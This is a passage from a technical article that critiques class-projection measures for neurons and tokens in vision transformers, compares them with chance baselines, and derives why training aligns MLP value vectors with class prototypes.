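The score is 1 if the correct class ranks first and 0.001 if it ranks last. A random ordering gives 0.5 on average. Vilas and colleagues also use a stricter measure, the identifiability rate, which is the share of tokens with a score of exactly 1. Random orderings would give a rate of 0.1%. They also measure the percentage of images in which the correct class ranks first for at least one image token. With 196 independent random tokens, that would happen in 17.8% of images, so a high percentage here is much less impressive than an equally high identifiability rate.

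Average identifiability can be high even when the correct class rarely ranks first. *Lab Note* (2026), a replication on class tokens of ViT-B/16, found identifiability of about 95% in layer 5, but the correct class ranked first for only about 10% of images. An average of 95% puts the correct class around 50th out of 1,000, which is far better than chance but may only mean that the token distinguishes dogs from vehicles.

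Vilas and colleagues prefer the head to a linear probe, a new classifier trained on the vectors of one layer, because a probe can pick up information the network doesn't use. They trained probes for every layer and token position of ViT-B/32, using ten examples per class. In some inner layers the probes were more accurate than the head. But when they removed image tokens in order of their probe scores, the scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the network's decision.

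The head can also detect information that the network doesn't use. *Lab Note* also reports an experiment that swapped class tokens among the images in batches of 128 at a chosen layer, so that each image usually continued with another image's class token. Accuracy dropped only when the swap was made in the last layers. At layer 5, the correct class already ranks highly when the head is applied to the class token, but the network hardly depends on the token's contents, presumably because later attention layers refill it from the image tokens.

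### Class similarity change rate

The class similarity change rate is meant to show how often a layer moves a token towards the correct class. Vilas and colleagues describe it as the share of tokens whose correct-class logit increases from a layer's input to its output. Their formula counts a token as a success when

$$e_c \cdot o > e_c \cdot x$$

where $x$ is the layer's input and $o$ its output. In their appendix, however, $o$ is only what the layer adds, before the sum with $x$. The token's logit actually increases when

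$$e_c \cdot (x + o) > e_c \cdot x, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad e_c \cdot o > 0$$

Either condition can hold without the other. Suppose a token has a cat logit of 5 and an MLP layer adds 1. The logit rises to 6, but the formula counts this as a failure because 1 is less than 5. If the logit is −3 and the layer adds −1, the logit falls to −4, but the formula counts this as a success because −1 is greater than −3.

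A random update passes the corrected condition 50% of the time. With the formula as written, this is true only if the logits of $x$ and $o$ vary around the same value. If a token's cat logit is already two standard deviations above the average logit of random updates, only 2.3% of random updates pass. Vilas and colleagues report that most MLP layers stay below chance on this measure. If their code follows the formula literally, this could happen even if every MLP update raised the correct logit. They also report a rate for whole blocks, which avoids the problem because a block's output includes its input in their notation, but this rate combines the effects of attention and MLP.

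The corrected condition would still count some unhelpful updates as successes, because a layer can also raise a rival class's logit by more or increase the $\sigma$ by which LayerNorm divides.

### Class-value agreement score

The class-value agreement score is the highest prototype alignment that any value vector in a layer has with a given class:

$$s_c = \max_j \frac{e_c \cdot v_j}{\lVert e_c \rVert\, \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

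Each layer therefore has 1,000 scores, one per class. Vilas and colleagues compute these scores for attention layers too, using the rows of the matrix that produces the layer's output as value vectors.

Taking the maximum cosine raises the score expected by chance well above zero. The cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.036. The largest of 3,072 such cosines, one for each neuron in an MLP layer, is typically about 3.5 standard deviations above zero, or 0.13. An attention layer has only 768 value vectors, so its chance level is about 0.11, which slightly favors MLP layers when the two are compared. For random vectors, the highest cosine across all pairs of neuron and class in an MLP layer would be about 0.18, because there are more than three million pairs.

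The score requires only one good match per class and doesn't depend on how many others there are, so it can miss a class direction that many neurons share. For example, 30 neurons could have value vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, each with a cosine of 0.1 with the cat prototype. Each cosine is below the chance level, but if all 30 neurons fire equally, their summed output has a cosine of $0.1 \times \sqrt{30}$, or about 0.55, with the prototype. Vilas and colleagues suggest that something like this happens in their network that averages the image tokens for its prediction, where single value vectors resemble the prototypes less.

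Like any measure based on prototype alignment alone, the score also does not measure how much a neuron suppresses rival classes, the length of its value vector or its activation. The rows of the classification head should be centred before the score is computed.

### Key-value agreement rate

The key-value agreement rate also takes activations into account. For each token and layer, Vilas and colleagues take the five neurons with the highest activations. They multiply each neuron's value vector by the head and list the neuron's five highest-scoring classes. In block 11 of ViT-B/32, for example, one neuron's list is racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball and croquet ball. The rate is the share of tokens for which the correct class appears in the lists.

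Their definition doesn't state whether one list has to contain the correct class or all five. A random list of five contains it with probability 0.005, so the chance levels are

$$1 - 0.995^5 \approx 2.5\% \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.005^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-12}$$

The first reading is more plausible, since the second would require all five of the most active neurons to promote the same class. Vilas and colleagues also explicitly accept a match with any of the five in their compositionality measure.

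Even 2.5% is a low baseline, because real lists tend to contain similar classes. ImageNet has about 120 dog breeds. If a dog image activates five neurons whose lists contain random breeds, the right breed appears in at least one list about 19% of the time. Neurons that respond to dogs in general could therefore produce this rate on dog images.

The rate can also miss the neurons that add the most. A neuron with activation 3 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.3. A neuron with activation 1 and a value vector of length 2 adds a vector nearly seven times as long, but ranks lower by activation alone. Geva and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by ranking neurons by activation multiplied by value vector length. A match also doesn't guarantee that a neuron helps the correct class. On a picture of a croquet ball, the neuron with the list of balls and rackets counts as a match,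 even though it raises the scores of four other classes more than the score of the correct one.

### Compositionality

A layer's output is the sum of many neurons' contributions, so the class whose logit it raises most may not be the top class of any single neuron. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the leopard logit and 2 to the jaguar logit, while another adds 3 to cheetah and 2 to jaguar. Their top classes are leopard and cheetah, but together they add 4 to jaguar and 3 each to leopard and cheetah.

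In 2020, Geva and colleagues compared each neuron's top-scoring word with that of its whole layer on 4,000 pieces of text. Between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active at once. In every layer, the layer's top word differed from every neuron's top word in at least about 68% of cases. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, it was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time.

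Vilas and colleagues compare the layer's top class with the top classes of only its five most active neurons, and count the output as compositional if none of them match. This condition is easier to satisfy than the original one, since a sixth neuron may well have the same top class as the layer, so the two papers' percentages aren't comparable. If the layer's top class were unrelated to the five neurons, it would match at least one of their top classes only 0.5% of the time. High compositionality is therefore the default, and only frequent matches are informative. Even then, a match doesn't show that the neuron determined the layer's top class, because hundreds of weaker neurons may favour the same class.

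They apply a similar comparison to the residual stream. For each token, they check whether the top class after an update matches that of the attention layer, the MLP layer, the stream before the update or none of these. In the language model that Geva and colleagues studied, the stream's top word rarely changed to the MLP layer's top word. When it did change, it was usually to a word that had been top in neither the stream nor the MLP layer.

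### Chance levels in other networks

The score expected by chance depends on the size of the network and the number of classes, so equal scores in two networks need not mean the same thing. Normalising all vectors to unit length, as Vilas and colleagues do to compare networks, doesn't remove the difference in chance scores.

| Expected from random directions | ViT-B/16, 1,000 classes | ViT-L/16, 1,000 classes | ViT-B/16, 100 classes |
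|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with identifiability 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Class-value agreement, MLP layer | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Class-value agreement, attention layer | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Key-value agreement, one match enough | 2.5% | 2.5% | 22.6% |
| Layer matches one of five neurons | 0.5% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

Vilas and colleagues use networks with random weights as their baseline. They run the same program without the trained weights, according to the instructions for their code as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms. Random weights point in all directions about equally, but trained weights may be concentrated in some directions. If the value vectors and prototypes of a trained network mostly lay within the same 100 dimensions, the best of 3,072 unrelated vectors would reach a cosine of about 0.35 with a prototype. A score of 0.3 would then not be evidence that a neuron had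 specialised in a class, even though it is more than twice the level for random weights. A stricter baseline would use random vectors that vary along the same directions as the trained ones. In 2022, Geva and colleagues partly did this by giving their random vectors the same mean and standard deviation as the real value vectors.

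## What did the measurements on vision transformers show?

In six of the seven networks that Vilas and colleagues examined, the late MLP layers contain value vectors that resemble class prototypes more closely than random weights do. The most active neurons in these layers also promote the correct class more often for images the network classifies correctly than for those it misclassifies. The seventh network, which averages its image tokens instead of using a class token, shows little of this pattern but is nearly as accurate as the others.

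### Class information in the image tokens

Vilas and colleagues took five random validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a part of ImageNet with outlines of the objects. The instructions for their code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, point to the 919-class version, so the sample has about 4,600 images. They applied each network's head to the image tokens of the last block.

| Network | What sets it apart | Tokens ranking the correct class first | Images with at least one such token | Accuracy |
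|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 blocks, 32-pixel patches | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 blocks, 16-pixel patches | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 24 blocks | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| MIIL | Pre-training data with better labels | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| Refinement | Extra module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR100 | Fine-tuned on 100 classes | 90.35% | – | – |
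| GAP | Averages the image tokens | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |

All seven rates are far above chance (0.1%, or 1% for the CIFAR100 network), but they are a poor guide to a network's accuracy. The MIIL network's rate is 11 points higher than ViT-B/16's, but its accuracy is only half a point higher.

Two other studies found similar rates in other copies of ViT-B/16. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) applied the head to one image token at a time and got the correct class 75.75% of the time on average, compared with 84.20% for the class token. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) counted only tokens that overlap the object's bounding box and found a rate of 72.7%.

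Misclassified images often contain tokens that favour the correct class. In ViT-B/32, the gap between 95.58% and 81.71% means that at least three quarters of the errors occur on images where some token ranks the correct class first. This is a lenient test, because a network that gives a few classes similarly high scores will probably rank each of them first somewhere in the image. For example, Karjauv tested Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to windows, on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Swin classified 18.0% of them correctly and ranked the correct class first somewhere in 51.1%. But its ordinary output already placed the correct class in the top five for 42.9%, so looking at individual tokens adds fairly little.

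### Where the tokens get this information

Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between image tokens in ViT-B/32, and the share of image tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, close to chance. The tokens probably need to exchange information because a single patch seldom shows enough to identify an object. But some of the drop may have occurred because the later layers received inputs unlike any from training. Blocking attention between the image tokens and the class token left the rate unchanged, so the image tokens don't depend on the class token for their class information.

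The class token can collect most of the information needed for classification in a single block. Ghiasi and colleagues left it out of the first 11 blocks of ViT-B/16 and inserted it at block 12, using the same vector for every image. Accuracy was still 78.61%.

Vilas and colleagues used the object outlines in ImageNet-S to compare tokens that show the object with tokens that show its surroundings. Object tokens moved towards the correct class in earlier blocks than background tokens did. By the last block of ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 71.91% of object tokens and 56.24% of background tokens. The rate for object tokens fell to 44.70% when the background tokens were removed from the input, and the rate for background tokens fell to 38.68% when the object tokens were removed.

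So the background tokens get some of their class information from the object, but they can also favour the class when the object is absent. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the class prototypes include information about typical surroundings. Alternatively, earlier layers may turn evidence from the surroundings into the same class direction that they produce for the object. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

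Karjauv found a much weaker effect of the background. When the object's bounding box was painted over, the share of images with at least one background token in ViT-B/16 that ranked the correct class first fell from 86.2% to 24.4%. A box hides more of the surroundings than an outline does, which may explain part of the difference. Removing tokens along an outline also leaves an object-shaped gap, and the position vectors of the remaining tokens preserve that shape. But painting has side effects too. In one test on a convolutional network, Karjauv used an image generator to remove a spider from its web, and the network correctly labelled the patches "spider web". After Karjauv painted over where the spider had been, some of the patches switched to "garden spider".

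### What the neurons add

Vilas and colleagues measured class-value agreement scores, which give the best match in a layer for each class. The scores in the deeper blocks were significantly higher than in networks with random weights. The highest scores were in the MLP layers. The researchers conclude that MLP layers make stronger class updates than attention layers.

That comparison depends on an arbitrary choice of vectors for attention layers. An attention head multiplies the tokens by a matrix $W_V$, mixes the results across tokens and multiplies by a second matrix $W_O$, with no non-linear function in between. For any invertible matrix $R$,

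$$W_V W_O = (W_V R)(R^{-1} W_O)$$

so replacing $W_V$ with $W_V R$ and $W_O$ with $R^{-1}W_O$ leaves the layer's output the same for every image. Yet it changes the rows of $W_O$, which Vilas and colleagues treat as the layer's value vectors. An attention layer could therefore write a class direction strongly without any single row resembling it. MLP neurons don't have this problem, because the GELU acts on each neuron separately.

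The key-value agreement rate measures how often the most active neurons favour the correct class. In the early blocks, it was higher in attention layers than in MLP layers. It peaked in the penultimate blocks for MLP layers and in the last blocks for attention layers, and the attention peaks were generally higher. Vilas and colleagues infer that attention layers promote classes more weakly but in more tokens. The arbitrary rows of $W_O$ also affect this measure, so the timing of the MLP peak is more reliable than the results for attention layers.

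The residual stream shows a similar order. In early blocks, its top class usually matched neither the attention layer's nor the MLP layer's. Matches were more common in later blocks, peaking in block 11 of the 12-block networks for the MLP layer and in the last block for the attention layer. Vilas and colleagues suggest that the MLP match peaks before the last block because the last MLP can't influence the prediction in networks with a class token. But the last MLP also updates the class token, so only its additions to image tokens can't influence the prediction.

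In every network except the averaging one, the key-value agreement rate in the penultimate MLP layers was significantly higher for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones. Most networks also showed a smaller difference in the deeper attention layers. Vilas and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons meaningfully affect performance, but the evidence is only correlational. A clear picture of a leopard would activate leopard neurons and also be easy to classify, even if the network's decision depended on something else. A more informative comparison would use the wrongly predicted class. If these neurons drive predictions, the active ones should favour jaguar when the network mistakes a leopard for a jaguar.

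In the penultimate MLP layers of the networks with a class token, the layer's top class was also the top class of one of its five most active neurons in 50% to 70% of cases, compared with about 0.5% for unrelated classes (4.9% in the CIFAR100 network). In attention layers, more than 70% of cases had no such match, except in the CIFAR100 network. The MLP result makes it plausible that a few neurons often set the direction of the layer's update. However, the other 30% to 50% of cases in the MLP layers had no match, and a layer's top class isn't necessarily the network's prediction.

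### Value vectors that favour families of classes

Vilas and colleagues also inspected some value vectors by hand. These three come from the MLP layer in block 11, each listed with the classes whose prototypes gave the highest scores.

| Network and neuron | Highest-scoring classes |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, neuron 4 | racket, tennis ball, ping-pong ball, volleyball, croquet ball |
| ViT-B/32, neuron 40 | wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider, harvestman, spider web |
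| ViT-B/16, neuron 21 | guinea pig, beaver, hare, hamster, catamaran |

Each vector favours a family of classes: ball sports, spiders and their relatives, or small furry animals and one boat. Some classes are linked because they often appear in the same photograph, as spiders and spider webs do. A neuron that raises all the spider classes about equally can move the prediction from dogs to spiders, but not from a garden spider to a barn spider.

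The lists leave out the scores, so they don't show how much the classes in a family differ. For neuron 40, the wolf spider might score far higher than every other class, and the list would still include four others.

Lists like these could also arise without specialised neurons. Similar classes tend to have similar rows in the classification head, so a random vector that scores high on one spider class will often score high on others. Vilas and colleagues report no random-vector baseline for their class lists, although Geva and colleagues reported one for words. Running random vectors through the same heads would show how many families of similar classes to expect by chance.

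It's also unclear how typical the examples are. Vilas and colleagues list seven neurons from ViT-B/32, all numbered 40 or below. If the numbers follow the order of the weight matrix, seven of roughly the first 40 neurons in a layer of 3,072 had lists worth showing. Such neurons would then be fairly common, but we still wouldn't know what most of the others favour.

### The network that averages its image tokens

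The GAP network, named after global average pooling, has no class token. Its value vectors resemble the prototypes less, its key-value agreement is limited, and it doesn't show the difference between correctly classified and misclassified images. Its accuracy is still within two points of ViT-B/16's. A vision transformer can evidently classify well without many neurons that individually resemble class prototypes, so such neurons can't explain the predictions of all vision transformers.

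Vilas and colleagues suspect that the GAP network spreads each class over many value vectors. This fits their finding that, in this network, the top class of the residual stream matches that of the MLP layer most often in the last block. The layer as a whole seems to write class information there, even though its individual value vectors resemble the prototypes less.

Averaging also puts less pressure on each token. Leaving aside normalisation and the head's added constants, the logit is the average of what the $N$ image tokens would score on their own:

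$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_c \cdot x_i$$

A class can rank first in this average without ranking first in any single token, just as a layer's top class can differ from the top class of every neuron in it. This could explain why the GAP network has the lowest share of tokens in which the correct class ranks first.

But averaging doesn't always lead to low rates. Karjauv measured 75.2% in Swin and 77.3% in MaxViT, a hybrid of convolution and attention, counting only positions that overlap the object's box. Both networks average their final vectors, but a small vision transformer that Karjauv trained with averaging reached only 49.7%. These networks differ in much more than how they combine tokens, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of averaging.

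Averaging may also make the tokens more alike. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) compared the two types of vision transformer and found that tokens in the higher layers of the averaging type correspond less closely to their own patches. The paper suggests that these tokens all have similar, global representations. If so, a neuron could fire weakly on every token and still have a large total effect.

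The spreading explanation can be tested directly in the last MLP layer, where no attention layer follows. There, a neuron's logit contribution to the whole image is

$$\bar a_j\,(e_c \cdot v_j)$$

where $\bar a_j$ is its average activation over the image tokens. A researcher could sort the 3,072 contributions to the correct class by size and count how many it takes to reach, say, 90% of the layer's total. If the explanation is right, the count should be much higher than for the class token in a comparable network, and the layer's summed output should have a much higher cosine with the prototype than any single value vector has. If the layer's total turns out to be small, the class information must come mostly from attention layers or earlier blocks.

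Two simpler explanations also need ruling out. The head rows of the GAP network might share a large common vector that lowers the raw cosines, which centring the rows would reveal. The difference could also come from training, since Vilas and colleagues examined only one such network. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that averaging works about as well as a class token but needs a different learning rate. Training several pairs of networks on the same data, with a suitable learning rate for each type, would show whether averaging itself weakens the alignment.

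### Extensions to other networks

Vilas and colleagues studied only image classifiers and note that the method needs adapting for models with other kinds of output. Most later extensions apply an output layer to tokens or whole components, and few cover individual neurons.

Karjauv took ten image encoders trained without class labels, kept their weights fixed and trained a new head for each on averaged vectors, using 80 classes of everyday objects. The head for DINOv3's ViT-B/16 classified single positions on the object correctly 77.9% of the time, compared with only 16.1% for the original DINO's ViT-B/16. Their accuracies on whole images were close, at 47.7% and 44.2%. Whether a head gives meaningful results on single tokens therefore depends heavily on how the encoder was trained. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) raises a related concern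 about large vision transformers with register tokens, which are extra tokens that store information about the whole image. The class token's features may not be aligned with those of the image tokens if the class token gets its information from the registers.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) applied the classification head to the class token after every block of ViT-B/16. Fine-tuning on heavily blurred images raised accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%. Among images where the correct class ranked first at any layer, it also did so at an earlier layer on average after fine-tuning. They didn't trace this change to particular neurons.

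Other researchers have used visual tokens or words in place of classes. *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) scores each component of BEiT by how much more it favours a visual token from the model's codebook that continues the figure than one that continues the background. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) turns the image tokens of a vision-language model into words. In one example, the tokens on a hat and a bowl give the object's name in the earliest layers, while those on a plate give "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onward.

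Class labels may also be too limited to describe what neurons do. A neuron that adds information about texture or position could score low for every class and still matter to later layers. Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Vision Transformers*, argue that class labels capture too little of what a vision transformer represents, and use an image generator to turn the contributions of its components into pictures.

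*Prompt the Unseen* (2025) examines individual neurons in the MLP layers of a vision-language model. For three neurons per layer, it collects the class labels of the image inputs that activate each neuron's key and projects its value vector onto the model's vocabulary. This analysis covers the keys, which Vilas and colleagues left for future work, but in a model that produces text instead of class scores.

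## Why would training align neurons with class prototypes?

When a neuron fires on cat images, gradient descent pushes its value vector towards the cat prototype and away from the prototypes of classes that the network confuses with cats. The vector is therefore pushed towards the difference between these prototypes, which only partly aligns with the cat prototype itself. For neurons whose output goes straight to the classification head, this follows from the formula for the loss. For earlier layers, the algebra supports only a rougher prediction, and the evidence from real networks is indirect.

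### The training step for a value vector

For an image of class $y$, the cross-entropy loss is $-\log p_y$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $c$ is $p_c - \delta_{cy}$, where $\delta_{cy}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. If only the head follows the neuron, the logit contains the term $a_j(e_c \cdot v_j)$, whose derivative with respect to $v_j$ is $a_j e_c$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ therefore adds

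$$\Delta v_j = \eta\, a_j\Big[(1-p_y)\,e_y - \sum_{c \neq y} p_c\, e_c\Big]$$

This leaves out the final LayerNorm. In the earlier example, neuron 1 alone gives cat, dog and car the probabilities 0.554, 0.371 and 0.075. If the image shows a cat, the bracket works out as follows.

| Class | Weight | Prototype | Weight times prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +0.446 | (1, 0) | (0.446, 0) |
| Dog | −0.371 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.223, −0.297) |
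| Car | −0.075 | (−1, 0) | (0.075, 0) |
| Sum | 0 | | (0.30, −0.30) |

The step has a cosine of 0.71 with the cat prototype, 0.90 with the centred cat prototype and 0.95 with the difference between cat and dog. Neuron 1's value vector starts at (2, 0), which points exactly along the cat prototype, so this step turns the vector slightly away from it.

The weights always sum to zero because the probabilities sum to one. Adding the same vector to every prototype therefore leaves the step unchanged, which is another reason to centre the rows before measuring alignment. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) derived the same weighted sum for language models in *Backward Lens* and describe it as dominated by the correct word's vector. No other vector has a larger weight, but the weights on the wrong words add up to the same size. If the network splits nearly all the probability between two classes,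 the step is almost exactly the difference between their prototypes.

The more rival classes there are, the closer the step comes to the direction of a single prototype. If the prototypes have equal length and are at right angles, the cosine between the step and the correct class's prototype is 0.71 with one rival and 0.93 with six equally likely rivals. If all classes have the same probability, the bracket is exactly the centred prototype, $e_y - \bar e$. Steps should therefore follow centred prototypes while the network still gives all classes similar probabilities, and follow contrasts such as leopard minus jaguar once only close rivals remain likely.

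### Why the neuron has to fire selectively

A value vector accumulates steps from every image on which the neuron fires. Suppose a neuron has the same activation $a$ on all images. Its total step over the training set is

$$\eta\, a \sum_c \Big(n_c - \sum_i p_c^{(i)}\Big) e_c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images of class $c$ and $p_c^{(i)}$ is the probability of that class for image $i$. The bracket is zero when the probabilities for a class add up to its number of images. Training the head's added constants pushes the network towards this balance, so a neuron that fires equally on everything gains almost no alignment.

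A neuron that fires on two similar classes comes to favour both. Suppose the network gives leopard images 60% leopard and 30% jaguar, and gives jaguar images the reverse. A neuron that fires only on leopards gets a weight of +0.4 for leopard and −0.3 for jaguar from one leopard image. If it fires equally on both classes, the updates from one image of each mostly cancel, leaving leopard and jaguar with a weight of 0.4 − 0.3 = +0.1 each, while the other classes share −0.2. This could explain the value vectors that Vilas and colleagues found to favour spiders or ball sports as a group.

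The key vector also changes in each step:

$$\Delta k_j = \eta\, g_j \Big[v_j \cdot \Big(e_y - \sum_c p_c e_c\Big)\Big]\hat x$$

where $g_j$ is the slope of GELU at the neuron's current input. For an active neuron the slope is usually positive, so if the value vector favours the correct class over the network's current guess, the key moves towards the image's vector and the neuron fires more strongly on similar images. Stronger firing then leads to larger steps for the value vector. A small accidental preference for cats can therefore grow from both ends.

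*A Theoretical Analysis of Mamba's Training Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Mamba, a sequence model without attention. In training runs on majority-voting data, "lucky" neurons grew steadily towards the class-relevant feature, while the others hardly changed. That feature is a direction in the data, not a head row, so the result supports the idea that an early advantage grows but doesn't measure prototype alignment.

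With weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the algebra also predicts where the process ends. At a point where the loss and the penalty balance, a value vector in the last MLP layer of a network with a class token satisfies

$$v_j = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\Big\langle a_j\Big(e_y - \sum_c p_c e_c\Big)\Big\rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the average over training images. The vector would then consist entirely of differences between prototypes. In a network with 100 classes, all 3,072 value vectors of that layer would lie in at most 99 of the 768 dimensions. A short fine-tuning run may stop well before this point, and the final LayerNorm would change the formula, but the weights of a trained network would show how close it came.

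### The head rows move too

The logit $e_c \cdot x$ depends on the row as well as on the class token $x$, so the row gets a step of its own:

$$\Delta e_c = \eta\,(\delta_{cy} - p_c)\,x$$

The correct row moves towards the image's vector and every other row moves away from it. In the example $x$ is (1, 0), so the cat row gains 0.446 in the first dimension, while the dog row loses 0.371 and the car row loses 0.075 (all multiplied by the learning rate). These changes cancel, as they do for any image:

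$$\sum_c \Delta e_c = \eta\Big(1 - \sum_c p_c\Big)x = 0$$

This is why plain gradient descent doesn't change the mean row. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) proves that this also holds with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

Weight decay shrinks the mean row. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived an exponential decay for the sum of the rows. Their measurements on VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on small images, matched it closely. One set of their runs used a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.005, at which the sum halves about every 1,400 steps.

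Adam has the opposite effect in language models, because it scales up the steps of rare words. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, and the length of the mean row vector ended up at 63% to 82% of the rows' average length. When they scaled the steps of all rows equally, the figure dropped to between 1% and 3%. The mean row should drift less in an image classifier with equally common classes, since the drift comes from differences in frequency.

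The row's step also opens a second route to alignment. The class token $x$ contains $a_j v_j$, so the cat row moves towards the value vectors of neurons that fire on cats, even if those neurons never change. Fine-tuning from a head of zeros, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues did, begins this way. While all rows are zero, the value vectors get no gradient at all. With equally common classes and no added constants yet, a first step computed on the whole training set gives

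$$e_c = \frac{\eta}{C}\,(\mu_c - \mu_G)$$

so every row starts out parallel to its centred class centroid. The rows initially adapt to whatever the pre-trained neurons already add.

An aligned neuron in a fine-tuned network therefore does not prove that training turned the neuron towards the class. Karjauv's heads make it possible to separate the two routes. They were trained on encoders with fixed weights, so any alignment beyond chance in those networks must come from the rows.

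### Layers further from the head

For a neuron in an earlier block, the gradient also passes through all the later layers. Suppose these layers turn the class token $x$ into $x + F(x)$, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $F$. In the formula for the step, each prototype $e_c$ is then replaced by

$$e_c + J^{\top} e_c$$

The first term reaches the neuron directly through the residual stream, and the second passes through the later layers. Suppose a later layer adds twice the class token's second entry to its first. For the earlier neuron, the cat prototype (1, 0) then becomes (1, 2). A value vector of (0, 1) has a cosine of zero with (1, 0), yet it raises the cat logit by 2 for each unit of activation. Training would align the neuron with (1, 2), which has a cosine of 0.45 with (1, 0).

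The matrix $J$ also varies between images because attention weights and neuron activations do. The second term is usually smaller when fewer layers follow, so alignment should be strongest in late layers. This isn't guaranteed, because one strong attention layer can change the direction as much as several weak ones.

In a network with a class token, the gradient reaches image tokens only through attention, which multiplies the prototypes by the attention layer's matrices. No attention follows the last block's MLP, so that MLP is trained only on the class token, which is one of 197 tokens per image in ViT-B/16. This may be why the most active MLP neurons favour the correct class most often in the second-to-last block, in a measure that counts all tokens.

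The averaging network is a problem for this account. Each of its image tokens feeds the head directly, so the formula for the step applies in the last MLP layer, with $a_j$ replaced by the neuron's average activation. Yet Vilas and colleagues found weaker alignment there than in networks with a class token. The step pushes every active neuron in proportion to its activation and doesn't favour concentrating a class in a few neurons, so a direct path to the head isn't enough to produce individually aligned neurons.

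### Gradients in trained language models

Katz and colleagues tested whether the correct answer's direction is still present in the gradient after backpropagation through the layers. They took 100 factual prompts, set a new answer for each, and computed the gradient of a single training step in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. They then multiplied the gradient vectors by the output matrix to see which words scored highest.

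When the prompt was "Obama grew up in" and the new answer was "Paris", the gradients in most layers of the smallest GPT-2 corresponded to "Paris", and those in some other layers corresponded to related words such as "Macron". In GPT-2 XL, the new answer was consistently at the extreme end of the ranking for the gradient at the last word of the prompt. The match was weaker in the first layers, where this way of translating vectors into words is also less reliable.

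Late layers may get the most direct push towards the output rows, but they didn't get the largest gradients in an experiment on GPT-2 XL. The largest came from the subject of the sentence in the first layers, and from the last word of the prompt around the second quarter of the network.

Katz and colleagues also replaced the gradient with the new answer's row alone, adding it to the value vectors of one MLP layer in proportion to each neuron's activation on the prompt. On 1,000 facts, this changed the answer to the given prompt about as reliably as specialised editing methods, but it carried over less well to paraphrases than ROME, one of those methods. The term for the correct answer can evidently account for much of the effect of a single edit. Ordinary training combines millions of steps for competing answers, usually with Adam, and its effect on any one neuron is harder to predict.

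### How alignment develops during training

Studies that follow networks through training have measured the rows of the output head, the firing of neurons or the geometry of whole layers. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tracked the head rows of several language models over 32 checkpoints. In the Pythia models, the rows reorganised most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, and word categories such as animals became detectable in them then.

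Early in training, the internal vectors developed faster than the prototypes, which are the rows of the output matrix. For the prompt "The keys to the cabinet", a vector from an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B favours "is" under that checkpoint's output matrix but "are" under the final one. He and colleagues found that raising only the output matrix's learning rate closed this gap sooner in small models. The derivation for value vectors treats the prototypes as fixed during a step, but early in training they are still changing. Low alignment at an early checkpoint could therefore come from an undertrained output matrix as easily as from unspecialised neurons.

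Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, tracked the class selectivity of neurons in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as it trained on ImageNet. They measured selectivity by comparing each neuron's average activation for the class that activated it most with its average for the other classes. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network during the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). It then fell within three to five epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

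They suggest that the network is nearly linear early in training, so later layers can reuse class information from earlier layers through the skip connections, which work like the residual stream. In the derivation's terms, neurons in early layers might then get a fairly consistent push towards each class until the later layers become more complex. However, their measure concerns what makes a neuron fire, not its value vector.

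Whole layers also become more organised by class with depth. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, 2023) found some neural collapse in most intermediate layers. Neural collapse is the late-training pattern in which images gather at their class centroids. Variation within classes shrank mostly in the shallower layers, while the angles between centroids kept growing with depth. *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks* (2021) found that a layer's vectors fit the labels poorly in random networks and better after training, especially in later layers. Both results are consistent with a stronger class signal near the head, but neither study examined value vectors.

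In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) prove a more general result. When classes are equally common and the weights are penalized, the best possible solutions of very deep transformers come close to full collapse, with each image's final vector nearly parallel to its class's row. For the usual MLP with two weight matrices, the proof needs the penalty to shrink towards zero as depth grows. In their experiments, deeper vision transformers collapsed more. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent finds such a solution. Also, a final vector can be parallel to a row even if none of the value vectors that contribute to it are.

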